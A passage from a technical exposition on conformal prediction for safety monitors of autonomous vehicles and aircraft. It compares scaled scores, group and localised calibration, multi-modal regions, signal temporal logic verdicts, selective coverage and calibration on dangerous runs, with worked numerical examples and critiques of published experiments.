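The marginal guarantee holds for any σ fixed before calibration. Coverage is the same in every situation only if the scaled errors have the same distribution in each, which the method does not guarantee.

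Suppose a car's sideways error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in 90 per cent of cases and 2 metres in the other 10 per cent. These difficult cases can be identified from past observations, and the calibration set is so large that C is practically exact. The table compares three scores at 95 per cent coverage (own calculation).

| Score | Radius, easy cases | Radius, difficult cases | Coverage, easy | Coverage, difficult |
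|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error | 1.45 m | 1.45 m | 99.6% | 53% |
| Scaled, σ = 0.5 and 2 m | 0.98 m | 3.92 m | 95% | 95% |
| Scaled, σ = 0.5 and 1 m | 1.11 m | 2.23 m | 97.4% | 73% |

With the right scales, the threshold is 1.96 and easy and difficult cases both have 95 per cent coverage. The average radius falls from 1.45 to 1.27 metres because easy cases are so common. In the last row, σ is half as large as it should be in difficult cases. Calibration raises the threshold to 2.23, which restores overall coverage, but most of the shortfall in difficult cases remains. This row has the smallest average radius of the three, 1.23 metres, so a small average region does not show that coverage is equal across easy and difficult cases.

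As with scales across forecast steps, only the relative sizes of σ matter. Values near zero turn harmless errors into huge scores. If this happens in more than a share δ of the recordings, C rises, which enlarges the regions in every situation. Adding a small constant to σ prevents this.

A learned scale is also limited to information about what has happened so far. Suppose that after a certain past, 95 per cent of pedestrians walk on and 5 per cent turn into the road, and nothing in that past distinguishes the two groups. A region that contains the paths of everyone who walks on and no one who turns has 95 per cent conditional coverage given that past, but zero coverage given a turn. Coverage given the past therefore does not guarantee coverage given the manoeuvre.

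### Learning the interval itself

A scale widens the region equally on both sides of the forecast. Conformalized quantile regression, which Romano, Patterson and Candès introduced in 2019, allows the interval to extend further on one side than the other. A network learns a lower and an upper quantile of the outcome, for example the 5th and 95th percentiles for 90 per cent coverage. To learn the 95th percentile, it minimizes a loss of 0.95 times the size of the error when the true value is above the estimate and 0.05 times the size of the error when it is below. Raising the estimate reduces the expected loss until only 5 per cent of true values lie above it.

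The learned interval has no guarantee, because the network may have learned the quantiles badly. The score measures how far the true value y lies outside the interval from q_low to q_high:

R = max(q_low − y, y − q_high).

The score is negative when y is inside the interval. For an interval from 760 to 790 metres, a true altitude of 752 metres scores 8, and one of 770 metres scores −10. The calibrated interval runs from q_low − C to q_high + C. If the network's intervals are generally too wide, C is negative and the intervals shrink. Coverage is again marginal, and C is the same for every interval. If the network is 10 metres too optimistic in dives and accurate in level flight, calibration still adjusts both by the same amount.

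Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal quantitative predictive monitoring of stochastic systems with conditional validity*, used such intervals to monitor simulated systems, including an automatic anaesthetic pump and a building with several heated rooms. Their intervals are for the robustness value ρ, which is positive if a trajectory meets its requirement and negative if it violates it. They simulated many futures from each test state and compared the intervals with the range of the middle 90 per cent of the simulated values.

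For the pump, the uncalibrated intervals covered 98.2 per cent of the values and had an average width of 0.448. Calibration reduced coverage to 89.8 per cent and the average width to 0.320, still well above the simulated range's width of 0.194. For one gene in a simulated four-gene network, calibration raised coverage from 84.2 to 89.7 per cent and the average width from 0.376 to 0.418.

For the pump, the narrower intervals also led the calibrated monitor to declare 3.5 per cent of the test states safe although a substantial share of their simulated futures contained violations. The uncalibrated monitor made no such errors. The single correction was right on average but evidently too optimistic in some states.

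Cairoli and colleagues calculate with 99 per cent confidence that true coverage for their smaller systems lies between 89.6 and 90.3 per cent. They treat at least 50,000 calibration trajectories as independent, but generated 50 from each starting state. If trajectories from the same state have similar scores, the range could be up to seven times as wide (own calculation).

### Calibrating each group separately

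An engineer can calibrate separately for the situations that worry her by sorting the recordings into groups, such as crossings, junctions and open road, and computing a threshold from each group's scores. If a new trajectory belongs to a group, its score is exchangeable with the others in that group, so coverage there is at least 1 − δ for any distribution. The impossibility result does not apply because each group has positive probability, so recordings from it accumulate. The engineer must define the groups before she sees the calibration errors.

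In the example with easy and difficult cases, separate thresholds would give the same radii as the correct scales, 0.98 and 3.92 metres, without the need to learn σ. Since the coverage holds within each group, it still holds overall if the groups become more or less frequent.

Each group now needs at least (1−δ)/δ recordings, which is 19 for 95 per cent coverage. If one trajectory in ten is a turn, 190 recordings contain 19 turns on average, but often fewer. A 95 per cent chance of at least 19 turns requires about 265 recordings (own calculation). The binomial margin for an unlucky calibration set raises the minimum to 90 recordings per group when β is 0.01. A dozen groups may therefore need more than a thousand recordings, even if all groups are equally common.

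Groups can also overlap. For example, a pedestrian may be both a child and close to a bus stop. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for every sufficiently large group that contains the new case, and use the highest threshold. They raise the calibration level by 1/K to allow for the chance that a group appears too small in the calibration set and is excluded.

This even works for infinitely many groups, such as every ball of similar pasts that contains at least a share g of all cases. Barber and colleagues prove that their regions are close to the best symmetric regions of this kind if the collection's *VC dimension* is at most a constant times gK/log²K. The VC dimension is the largest number of points from which the collection's sets can select every possible subset. For balls in d dimensions it is d + 1, so 41 for the pedestrian's 40 coordinates. For g = 0.1, gK/log²K only reaches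 41 at about 48,000 recordings (own calculation). Barber and colleagues also leave open how to find the largest threshold efficiently. A handful of named groups is therefore much more practical.

Group calibration and learned scales work well together because the learned scale σ adapts the radius within each group, while a separate threshold for each group guarantees its coverage even if σ is wrong for the group as a whole. This combination is the natural choice for a monitor with one or two known dangerous situations.

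### Weighting similar recordings more heavily

Groups have sharp boundaries, so a pedestrian 4.9 metres from a crossing may get a different threshold from one 5.1 metres away. *Localised* conformal prediction instead weights each recording by how similar its past is to the current one. The weight may fall gradually as similarity decreases, or it may be 1 for the k most similar recordings and 0 for the rest. C is then the smallest score for which the recordings scoring C or less hold at least 1 − δ of the total weight. The total includes a weight of 1 for the new case, whose score is treated as infinite.

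If the recordings' weights add up to W, the infinite score holds a share 1/(W + 1) of the total weight. C is therefore finite only if W is at least (1−δ)/δ, which is the usual minimum with W in place of K (own calculation). For 95 per cent coverage, W must be at least 19 for every past the monitor observes, the equivalent of 19 fully similar recordings.

The weights change with every new case, so the ranking argument no longer applies directly. To restore marginal coverage, the method chooses a stricter level for each case. It checks candidate levels by centring the weights on each calibration recording and counting how many recordings the resulting thresholds would cover. This search has to run during operation. In a simple version, the computation grows with the square of the number of calibration points, but Cairoli and colleagues cite a much faster version.

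They write the resulting guarantee as if it held at every state, which the impossibility result rules out. They describe only marginal coverage as proven and call the rest "quasi-conditional". In their experiments, which used the ten nearest neighbours, coverage varied much less from state to state than with a single correction. For the anaesthetic pump, the average width fell from 0.320 to 0.241, and the share of states wrongly declared safe fell from 3.5 to 0.5 per cent. Results were weaker for two rooms in a four-room building, where average coverage was about 88 per cent against a target of 90.

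### Futures with several branches

A single ball or interval suits a future that varies around one likely outcome, but at a junction the future may split. Suppose cars are equally likely to go straight or turn, the typical end points of the two manoeuvres are 16 metres apart, and every car ends up within 2 metres of the typical end point for its manoeuvre. A forecaster that minimises average squared error predicts the midpoint, where no car goes. A disc around that forecast needs a radius of about 10 metres to contain both groups of end points. Its area is 314 square metres, while two discs of radius 2 metres have a total area of 25 square metres (own calculation). The large disc also covers the space between the branches, so a monitor would warn about a car waiting there.

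If a forecaster always predicts the more common manoeuvre, its regions can meet the coverage target while missing every car that makes the other one. Suppose 8 per cent of cars turn, and a disc of radius 2 metres around the straight end point achieves 92 per cent coverage. The disc meets a 90 per cent target but contains none of the turning cars. A 95 per cent target requires covering some of them, which increases the radius to at least 14 metres.

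To build a density-based region, the designer estimates the probability density of each future position and uses the negative of that density as the score. The region contains every position whose density is above a calibrated threshold, so it can have any shape and can even split into separate pieces. However, a planner has to check its path against the region many times a second, which is difficult when a neural network defines the region's boundary. Calculating the distance to a region is easy if the region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025), a study of medical images, also notes that non-convex regions can cause problems for later decisions.

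Tumu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Conformal Prediction Regions with Simple Structures by Optimizing Convex Shape Templates*, therefore approximate the dense areas with a few simple shapes. They divide the calibration data into two parts and use the first to design the shapes:

1. Compute the error of each forecast as a vector, so that its direction counts as well as its size.
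2. Estimate the density of these errors by placing a small bell curve on each one and adding the curves up.
3. Divide the space into grid cells and collect the densest cells until they hold a share 1 − δ of the probability.
4. Group these cells into clusters around the peaks of the density, with an algorithm that doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance.
5. Fit the smallest ellipsoid, box or convex hull around each cluster.

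They then combine the shapes into one score and calibrate it on the second part of the data. As with the weights for forecast steps, calibrating on separate data keeps the marginal guarantee valid even if the shapes fit badly. The grid requires a lot of computation when the error has many dimensions.

In a vehicle example, all the regions reached the 90 per cent coverage target. Convex hulls had 69 per cent less area than a circular region, ellipsoids 67 per cent less and boxes 59 per cent less.

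These shapes describe the forecaster's typical errors over all recordings, and the monitor moves the same shapes to each new forecast. If the forecaster often misses right turns, the region includes an area for right turns even at a junction that has no right turn. Because the method collects the densest cells first, it may completely drop a branch with a probability well below δ. A small region with the correct marginal coverage may therefore still miss a rare but dangerous manoeuvre.

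### One interval for each manoeuvre

Calibrating each branch separately protects coverage on the rare ones. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) does this for robustness values rather than positions. In one of its simulations, a car approaches a crossroads where it may go straight or turn left but must not turn right. A single interval for the robustness ρ has to run from clearly safe to clearly unsafe values, and it doesn't show which manoeuvre is unsafe.

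Their monitor uses a diffusion model, trained on 3,000 trajectories, to generate many possible futures from the current state. A classifier sorts these by manoeuvre, or *mode*. For each mode, the monitor computes ρ for every generated future and takes the 5th and 95th percentiles as a provisional interval. It then corrects the interval by the quantile-regression method, using only calibration trajectories of that mode. If that mode occurs, the corrected interval contains the true ρ with probability at least 90 per cent. The union of the intervals has at least 90 per cent marginal coverage.

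The table compares these intervals with a single interval for all modes, assuming the classifier is exact. Width refers to the union of the intervals.

| Simulation | Single interval: width (coverage) | Separate intervals: width | Coverage by mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal with three stable levels | 23.20 (93.6%) | 10.80 | 90.5, 90.4, 89.9% |
| Crossroads, no right turn | 15.37 (92.6%) | 7.42 | 99.7, 95.3, 96.0% |
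| Crossroads, distance from another car | 10.02 (90.0%) | 11.86 | 93.9, 86.6, 89.4% |
| Crossroads, both rules and a pedestrian | 15.03 (91.4%) | 8.46 | 97.3, 92.6, 95.6% |
| Robot among obstacles | 1.09 (93.5%) | infinite | 86.2, 90.1, 90.3, 88.0% |

When the modes had clearly different robustness values, the separate intervals were about half as wide in total as the single interval. Under the no-right-turn rule, the monitor always identified the unsafe manoeuvre. When the requirement was only to keep a distance from the other car, all three manoeuvres were safe, and the separate intervals were 18 per cent wider than the single one.

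Cairoli and colleagues state that coverage always meets the target in each mode, but their figures include 86.2, 86.6 and 88.0 per cent. Chance may explain part of the shortfall. They tested 200 starting states. If each state counted as one yes-or-no observation, the standard deviation of the measured coverage would be about two percentage points, or more for a rare mode (own calculation).

The infinite width for the robot comes from two routes that it rarely takes. The calibration data and the generated futures contain too few examples of these routes, so in some states the monitor cannot give a finite interval. When a learned classifier replaced the exact one, coverage for both routes was 100 per cent, as it always is with infinite intervals. A learned classifier also changes the guarantee, which then applies to the classifier's labels and not to the true manoeuvres. In the other simulations,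 using a learned classifier changed the widths by at most about 3 per cent.

Separate intervals are most useful when the monitored vehicle can still choose its manoeuvre, because it can compare the options and reject the unsafe one. If another driver chooses the manoeuvre, the monitor has to allow for every branch, including the unlikely ones.

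## From a region to a warning

A prediction region shows where the aircraft may be, but the pilot wants to know whether it will stay above 750 metres. For a single altitude limit, the monitor only has to compare the region's lower edge with the limit. Other requirements combine several conditions and deadlines. For instance, a car that drifts from the centre of its lane may have to return within five seconds and then stay there for another five. Signal temporal logic (STL) expresses such requirements precisely and assigns each trajectory a robustness value ρ, which measures how well it meets them.

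### Requirements as numbers

An STL formula starts from conditions on a single state, written h(x) ≥ 0. For the aircraft, h(x) is the altitude minus 750 metres. Operators such as "and", "or", "not", "always", "eventually" and "until" combine these conditions. With G as the symbol for "always", the aircraft's requirement is

G[0, 200] (altitude ≥ 750).

The rules for computing ρ follow the structure of the formula:

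- A single condition has the value h(x).
- "And" and "always" take the smallest value of their parts.
- "Or" and "eventually" take the largest.
- "Not" reverses the sign.

"Until" combines a minimum and a maximum in a similar way. For the aircraft, ρ is the lowest altitude in metres over the next 200 steps, minus 750. A flight that descends to 780 metres has ρ = 30, and one that descends to 741 metres has ρ = −9.

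Taking the smallest value can mean comparing quantities in different units. Suppose the requirement also limits the bank angle, and the aircraft stays 30 metres from one limit and 5 degrees from the other. Then ρ is 5, although metres and degrees are not comparable. The engineer should scale each margin first, for example by dividing it by the smallest margin she would find comfortable.

The monitor must also be able to check the requirement from a finite forecast, so every time interval in the formula must be bounded. The forecast horizon H must reach the last state that can affect ρ.

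### Two ways to calibrate the verdict

Lindemann and colleagues propose a direct and an indirect algorithm. The direct one applies the rules above to the observed and forecast states, which gives a predicted robustness ρ̂. The score of a calibration trajectory is

R = ρ̂ − ρ,

which is positive if the forecast was too optimistic. The engineer computes C from the K scores as usual, and the monitor returns "safe" if ρ̂ > C. If the new trajectory's score is at most C, its true robustness is at least ρ̂ − C, which is then positive.

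The indirect algorithm first calibrates a radius for each forecast step, using the union bound to cover all H steps. It then replaces the value of each condition with the lowest value that h takes anywhere in the ball around the forecast state. Applying the same rules to these values gives a worst-case robustness, and the monitor returns "safe" if it is positive. The engineer must first rewrite the formula without "not", because "not" reverses the sign and would turn a lower bound into an upper one. Every formula can be rewritten this way.

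In an invented example, the forecast altitudes at three steps are 900, 780 and 860 metres, with radii of 10, 40 and 60 metres. The lower edges are 890, 740 and 800 metres, so the worst-case robustness is −10 and the indirect monitor warns. The predicted robustness is 30, so if C is 25, the direct monitor returns "safe".

The direct monitor is usually less cautious because its score counts only errors that affect ρ. The score is negative when the aircraft flies higher than forecast, and an error at a step where the aircraft is far above the limit has no effect. The state radii count errors in both directions and at every step. The aircraft may also be unable to fly any path through the worst states in successive balls.

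This order can reverse on a particular flight. If the forecast altitudes are 765, 820 and 900 metres, the lowest point comes at the first step, where the radius is only 10 metres. The worst-case robustness is then 5, and the indirect monitor returns "safe". The direct monitor subtracts the same 25 metres wherever the lowest point occurs, so it warns.

For 95 per cent coverage, the direct algorithm needs 19 calibration trajectories for any horizon, while the union bound needs 3,999 for a horizon of 200 steps. An engineer can avoid collecting most of these extra trajectories by calibrating the state regions with one score for the whole path.

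In return, the indirect monitor shows which condition is at risk and at which step. Lindemann and colleagues suggest using this to change the plan. The state regions don't depend on the requirement, so one calibration serves any number of requirements within the horizon. All the resulting lower bounds on ρ hold together with probability at least 1 − δ because they follow from the same event. The direct algorithm needs a new C for each requirement. If several bounds must hold together, it also needs a smaller δ or a joint score. The indirect monitor may be worth its extra conservatism for a vehicle whose requirements change from one mission to the next.

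### Predicting ρ without a path

Some monitors predict safety without forecasting a path. Neural predictive monitoring trains a network to predict from the current state whether the system can reach an unsafe one, and the quantile networks of Cairoli and colleagues predict ρ. Lindemann and colleagues object that such networks need computationally demanding retraining whenever the requirement changes. A path forecaster needs only a new threshold, and the indirect algorithm doesn't need even that. Lindemann and colleagues also note that a monitor Cairoli and colleagues published at the same time as their own work assumes a Markovian system, in which the next state depends on the past only through the current state.

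A network trained on ρ can nevertheless be more accurate. Suppose an aircraft at 800 metres is about to dip to 740, with equal probability at step 50 or step 150. A forecaster that minimises average squared error predicts a dip to 770 at both steps, so ρ̂ is 20, although ρ is −10 in either case. A network trained on ρ could learn the value −10. In general, the lowest point of an average path is never below the average of the lowest points, so a forecast of the average path tends to be too optimistic about "always", which takes a minimum, and too pessimistic about "eventually", which takes a maximum.

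Calibration enlarges C to compensate, but by the same amount in every situation. A network trained on ρ is therefore a good candidate for a monitor with one permanent requirement, such as a minimum altitude, but a path forecaster is better when there are many changing requirements.

### The aircraft and car experiments

For the F-16, Lindemann and colleagues used 1,520 simulated flights for training, 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing, with δ = 0.05. They made every forecast 2.3 seconds into the flight (step 230). The direct threshold is the 5,397th smallest of the 5,680 scores. For the indirect algorithm, each step has a failure probability of 0.05/200 = 0.00025, so p = ⌈5,681 × 0.99975⌉ = 5,680. The radius at each step is therefore the largest calibration error at that step (own calculation), so a single unusual flight can determine it. As expected, the indirect estimates of ρ were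 more conservative.

The second experiment used CARLA, a driving simulator, to test two neural networks that each steered a car through a long 180-degree left turn. One network had learned to imitate an expert. The other used a control barrier function, learned from expert demonstrations, which restricts the steering to keep the car within a safe set of states. The starting position and the noise on the controls varied at random. For each controller, the experiment used 700 trajectories for training, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing.

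The first requirement was that the car stay within 2.25 of the lane centre after ten seconds of driving. The second was that whenever its distance from the centre reaches 1.25, a five-second period at or below 1.25 must begin within five seconds. Both requirements used the same forecasting networks.

Lindemann and colleagues tested only the direct algorithm on the car, because CARLA runs in real time and recordings are slow to collect. With 200 calibration trajectories, the union bound gives finite radii for at most ten forecast steps (own calculation). The table shows each result out of 100 test runs.

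| Test | Score at most C | No violation after "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| F-16, direct | 96 | 100 |
| F-16, indirect | not reported | 100 |
| Imitation controller, distance limit | 95 | 99 |
| Barrier controller, distance limit | 95 | 100 |
| Imitation controller, return to centre | 98 | 99 |
| Barrier controller, return to centre | 92 | 98 |

The measured coverage of 92% is compatible with the guarantee, because coverage measured with 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs has a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points (own calculation).

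The last column counts every run except those in which the monitor returned "safe" and a violation followed, so a monitor that always warned would score 100. Lindemann and colleagues plot the true and predicted robustness of the test runs, but do not report how many were unsafe or how many received a "safe" verdict. The two failures in the last row would be 2 per cent of the "safe" verdicts if all 100 runs received one, and 10 per cent if only 20 did.

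### What "safe" guarantees

If the direct monitor returns "safe" and the requirement is violated, then ρ̂ > C and ρ ≤ 0, so the score ρ̂ − ρ is larger than C. This happens with probability at most δ, and therefore

P("safe" and violated) ≤ δ.

The same bound holds for the indirect monitor, because a false "safe" is possible only if some state leaves its region. However, a pilot who sees "safe" is interested in the probability of a violation given that verdict. The bound for this is weaker:

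P(violated | "safe") ≤ δ / P("safe").

If the monitor returns "safe" in 20 per cent of runs and δ is 0.05, up to 25 per cent of those runs may violate the requirement.

In an invented example that comes close to this limit, 200 of 1,000 flights have a forecast lowest altitude of 790 metres. The forecast is right for 152 of them, but the other 48 descend to 740. The remaining 800 flights have a forecast of 760 metres, which is right for 780 of them, while 20 descend to 740. The scores are 0 for 932 flights, 20 for 20 flights and 50 for 48 flights, so with a large calibration set and δ = 0.05, C is 20 metres. The monitor returns "safe" for the 200 flights with a predicted robustness of 40, and 24 per cent of them descend below the minimum altitude. It warns about the other 800, although only 2.5 per cent of them do.

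Coverage is 95.2 per cent, as intended. But the rule selects flights with high predicted robustness, including those whose forecast is far too high. A sensible predictor would rarely be this misleading, but the coverage guarantee allows it.

Lindemann and colleagues word their theorem more strongly, as P(satisfied) ≥ 1 − δ if ρ̂ > C, which a reader could easily take as the probability for the flight in question. According to a footnote, the probabilities are unconditional. But the unconditional probability that a flight meets the requirement does not depend on the verdict. If 10 per cent of all flights violate the limit, that probability is 90 per cent, and a favourable forecast for one flight cannot raise it to 95. The proof bounds the probability that a flight is both declared "safe" and violates the requirement, which is also the bound tested in the last column of the table.

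Lindemann and colleagues also suggest searching for the smallest δ at which the monitor still returns "safe". In the example of 1,000 flights, this δ is about 4.8 per cent for the 200 flights that appear safe, although 24 per cent of those flights violate the limit. The smallest δ may help rank flights by risk, but it is not the probability that a given flight will fail.

The joint bound also limits missed violations only weakly when violations are rare. If 2 per cent of runs violate the requirement, a monitor that never warns gives a false "safe" in 2 per cent of runs, which meets a δ of 0.05. The share of violations that a monitor misses is at most δ/P(violated). To guarantee a share of at most 10 per cent here, the engineer would have to set δ to 0.002, which takes at least 499 calibration runs (own calculation).

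### Coverage among the runs declared safe

Statisticians know this problem as selective coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe someone who follows up a case only if its predicted value exceeds a cutoff. Among those cases, the prediction intervals may have coverage below 1 − δ. A monitor that gives the verdict "safe" only when ρ̂ exceeds C selects cases in the same way.

The loss can be large. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an earlier analysis of drug-discovery data by Jin and Candès, in which more than 30 per cent of the prediction sets that marked a compound as active were wrong, although the nominal failure probability was 1 per cent. This is consistent with an overall failure rate of 1 per cent if such sets make up at most about 3 per cent of the total (own calculation).

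Jin and Ren restore coverage by calibrating only on cases that would have passed the same selection. Their method swaps each calibration case with the new case, repeats the selection, and adds the calibration case to the *reference set* if it is selected in the new case's place. Given the selection, the new case is exchangeable with the reference set, so the usual threshold computed from that set gives coverage of at least 1 − δ among selected cases. The selection rule must not depend on the order of the calibration data. Their framework includes selection by the lower end of a preliminary prediction interval, which is the rule the direct monitor uses.

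Two calibration sets make this simpler for a monitor. The engineer computes C from the first set and fixes it. From the second set, she keeps only the runs with ρ̂ > C and computes a new threshold C₂ from their scores. Among new runs with ρ̂ > C, the true robustness is then at least ρ̂ − C₂ with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example, 48 of the 200 selected flights have a score of 50, so C₂ is 50 and the lower bound on ρ is 40 − 50 = −10. The monitor should therefore withdraw all its "safe" verdicts.

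A monitor that withdraws only some verdicts is selecting again. If it confirms "safe" when ρ̂ also exceeds C₂, the probability of a violation given a confirmed verdict is at most δ divided by the share of verdicts it confirms. With δ = 0.05 and 90 per cent confirmed, this bound is 5.6 per cent (own calculation), far below 25 per cent. The second set needs at least 19 runs with ρ̂ > C. If one run in five qualifies, collecting them takes 95 recordings on average.

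### Calibrating on dangerous runs

An engineer who mainly fears missed dangers can calibrate on dangerous runs only. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, do this for driver warnings and robot grasping. In the notation used here, the procedure is:

1. From the recordings, keep the M runs that violated the requirement.
2. Compute the predicted robustness ρ̂ of each, using only what the monitor knew at the time.
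3. Let C be the p-th smallest of these M values, with p = ⌈(M+1)(1−δ)⌉.
4. In operation, warn if ρ̂ is at most C.

If a new run is dangerous, its predicted robustness is exchangeable with the M recorded ones, so it is at most C with probability at least 1 − δ. On average, the monitor therefore misses at most a fraction δ of dangerous runs, however rare they are. Suppose 19 recorded flights descended below 750 metres, and the largest predicted margin among them was 22 metres. To catch 95 per cent of such flights, the monitor warns whenever the predicted margin is 22 metres or less.

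Luo and colleagues state a slightly weaker bound on the miss rate, δ + 1/(M+1), because their algorithm in effect rounds p down instead of up. They compensate by choosing a smaller δ. A 5 per cent limit on the miss rate requires at least 19 dangerous examples, and they recommend about 30 to keep false alarms low. They also prove that too few examples make false alarms unavoidable for any rule based only on the ranking of the predictions. With nine dangerous examples and the same limit, such a rule must warn in at least half of all safe situations (own calculation from their bound).

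Their driving tests used a trajectory predictor called Trajectron++ on two datasets, nuScenes and Lyft. They took one random trajectory from each recorded scene, to keep the examples exchangeable, and called a situation unsafe if the weighted distance to another road user was too small. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples from nuScenes and about 50 from Lyft, the average miss rate over 100 random splits stayed within the bound. On nuScenes, false alarms were well below 1 per cent. But the nuScenes examples came from a validation set of only 105 scenes, so about half or more of the scenes counted as unsafe. Separating close encounters from distant ones is probably easier than recognising the few that end in a collision.

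On Lyft, with δ = 0.06, the variance of the miss rate between trials was 0.0014, which Luo and colleagues describe as very low. That is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half the target (own calculation). A manufacturer who calibrates only once may therefore install a monitor that misses 10 per cent of dangers. Luo and colleagues argue that protecting against an unlucky calibration set takes on the order of 1/δ² examples, but they derive this estimate from Hoeffding's inequality. The binomial calculation for split calibration shows that 90 independent dangerous runs are enough to limit misses to 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence.

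In the grasping test, the monitor had to predict when a robot would fail to pick up an object. At δ = 0.05, it missed 5 per cent of the failures and gave false alarms for 11 per cent of the successful grasps. At δ = 0.1, it missed 10 per cent of the failures and gave false alarms for 4 per cent of the successful grasps. When random noise replaced the predicted probability of success, the miss rate still stayed within the bound, but the monitor gave false alarms for 90 to 95 per cent of the successful grasps.

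Calibrating on dangerous runs saves little data if the engineer waits for them to occur naturally. Limiting misses to 10 per cent takes nine dangerous runs. If 2 per cent of runs are dangerous, collecting nine takes about 450 runs on average, compared with the 499 computed above for ordinary calibration (own calculation). She can instead stage dangerous runs in a simulator or on a test track, because the guarantee does not depend on how frequent they are. But the staged dangers must be of the same kinds, and in the same proportions, as the real ones. If she stages only sudden braking, the guarantee does not extend to pedestrians who step into the road.

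### Separate thresholds for safe and unsafe

*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on a much harder prediction task. Its driving monitor uses a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together. The model receives a fixed question about safety and a front-camera image with the planned path drawn on it. A simple classifier, trained on the model's internal state, then estimates the probability that following the path for 2.5 seconds will cause a collision.

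The method calibrates separate thresholds for the labels "safe" and "unsafe", giving more weight to recordings whose scenes resemble the current one. It outputs the set of plausible labels, and the monitor warns whenever that set includes "unsafe". Marques and colleagues tested it in CARLA on 15,321 frames from scenarios not in the calibration data, aiming to flag 90 per cent of dangerous frames. The table gives results for the base models Qwen and Cosmos.

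| Version | Dangers flagged, Qwen / Cosmos | False alarms, Qwen / Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 4.6% / 39.1% | 0.3% / 1.9% |
| One final threshold for both labels | 70.9% / 66.7% | 15.4% / 11.9% |
| Separate thresholds, no weighting by scene | 77.5% / 80.5% | 27.7% / 30.4% |
| Full method | 89.6% / 88.4% | 51.8% / 44.5% |

The full method comes close to the target, but about half of the safe frames also trigger an alarm. With Qwen, only 25 per cent of the alarms are correct. Among frames without an alarm, 4 per cent are dangerous, compared with 16 per cent of all test frames (own calculation). The monitor therefore provides information, but a driver would hardly tolerate this many false alarms.

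The third row casts doubt on the guarantee in this experiment. If the data were exchangeable, separate thresholds alone should flag at least 90 per cent of dangers on average, but they flagged only about 80 per cent. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that the data are not exchangeable, because frames from the same drive are correlated and the test scenarios differ from the calibration scenarios. The full method relies on the same assumption, and its results are sensitive to how it measures similarity between scenes. Its 89.6 per cent is therefore an empirical result from a study with 30 scenarios in total, and the theorem does not guarantee a similar figure in new scenarios.

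Calibration on the label "safe" instead limits false alarms. The engineer finds a low quantile of predicted robustness among runs that ended well. With 19 successful flights, she can use the lowest value. The predicted robustness of a new successful flight falls below that value with probability at most 5 per cent, so a monitor that warns only below it raises false alarms in at most 5 per cent of successful runs. This method requires no recorded failures, which is useful for a new robot that has hardly ever failed. However, it does not limit missed dangers. If the predictor returned random noise, the monitor would miss about 95 per cent of them.

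The two limits can conflict. Suppose the threshold from dangerous flights is 22 metres and the one from successful flights is 12. The monitor must warn at predicted margins up to 22 metres to miss at most 5 per cent of dangers, but it may warn only below 12 to keep false alarms at 5 per cent. Between 12 and 22 metres, it cannot satisfy both limits. More recordings make the thresholds more reliable. But if the predicted values of safe and unsafe cases overlap, even unlimited data cannot separate them, as Luo and colleagues note, and the monitor needs a better predictor.

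A monitor can report such cases as unclear instead of choosing one label. In the tests by Marques and colleagues, both labels remained plausible for 37.6 per cent of frames with Qwen and 33.6 per cent with Cosmos. They suggest these frames could trigger a different response from a clear alarm. For example, a car might slow down when the verdict is unclear and brake hard only when "safe" is no longer plausible.

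### Checking more than once

These guarantees apply to one check per run, made at a time fixed before calibration. In the F-16 study, the calibration scores come from forecasts at step 230, so the threshold has no guarantee at step 500, where the aircraft may be in a different part of the manoeuvre. The check can also be timed by an event, such as the altitude first dropping below 1,000 metres. The engineer then calibrates at the moment the event occurs in each recording and leaves out recordings in which it never occurs.

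Most monitors check many times during a run, so a false "safe" is more likely over the whole run than at a single check. Calibration for a single time step does not show how much more likely.

Luo and colleagues also note that several snippets from one drive can each be exchangeable with the calibration data while the monitor's failures on them are correlated. They consider this acceptable for individual drivers, few of whom will face more than one collision. It is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, where many warnings could fail at once.

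To cover all checks in a run, the engineer can run the monitor on each calibration recording at every time it would check in operation. Let ρ̂(t) and ρ(t) be the predicted and true robustness for the check at time t. The recording's score is

R = max over t of (ρ̂(t) − ρ(t)),

and C follows from the K scores as usual. The probability that a run contains any false "safe" is then at most δ. Scales fixed on the training data, like those for forecast steps, can prevent one difficult stage of the run from determining the threshold everywhere. Long runs offer more opportunities for a large error, so the calibration runs must have the same distribution of lengths as those in operation. Alternatively, the guarantee can refer to a fixed period, such as ten minutes of driving.

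A monitor calibrated on dangerous runs needs to warn only once per run, rather than at every check, as long as the warning comes early enough to act on. Suppose a driver needs one second to react. The score of a dangerous recording is then the lowest ρ̂(t) at any check at least one second before the violation, and C is the p-th smallest of the M scores. A monitor that warns as soon as ρ̂(t) is at most C gives a timely warning in at least a fraction 1 − δ of dangerous runs.

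To limit false alarms, the score is the lowest ρ̂(t) over a whole successful run. If a monitor checks ten times a second, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per check would mean an average of 30 false alarms in every minute of safe driving. Calibration on whole runs instead keeps 95 per cent of successful runs free of false alarms.

The recordings of dangerous runs must show what happens when nobody reacts to a warning. If a driver brakes in response to one and avoids the collision, the recording looks like a successful run with a false alarm. Engineers therefore need recordings made with the warnings switched off, which for real dangers usually means using a simulator.

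## Calibrating for a limited change of conditions

A simulator can supply dangerous runs with the warnings switched off, but simulated pedestrians may not walk like real ones. If an engineer calibrates on simulated recordings and runs the monitor on a real road, the new score comes from a different distribution than the K recorded scores, so the scores are no longer exchangeable. Calibrating in another city or in calmer traffic causes the same problem. When forecasts are worse in operation than in the recordings, the new score tends to rank near the top, and the prediction region misses the true trajectory too often.

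The possible loss depends on the *total variation distance* between the two score distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also describe it as the smallest share of cases that must change to turn one distribution into the other. "The score is at most C" is one such event, so

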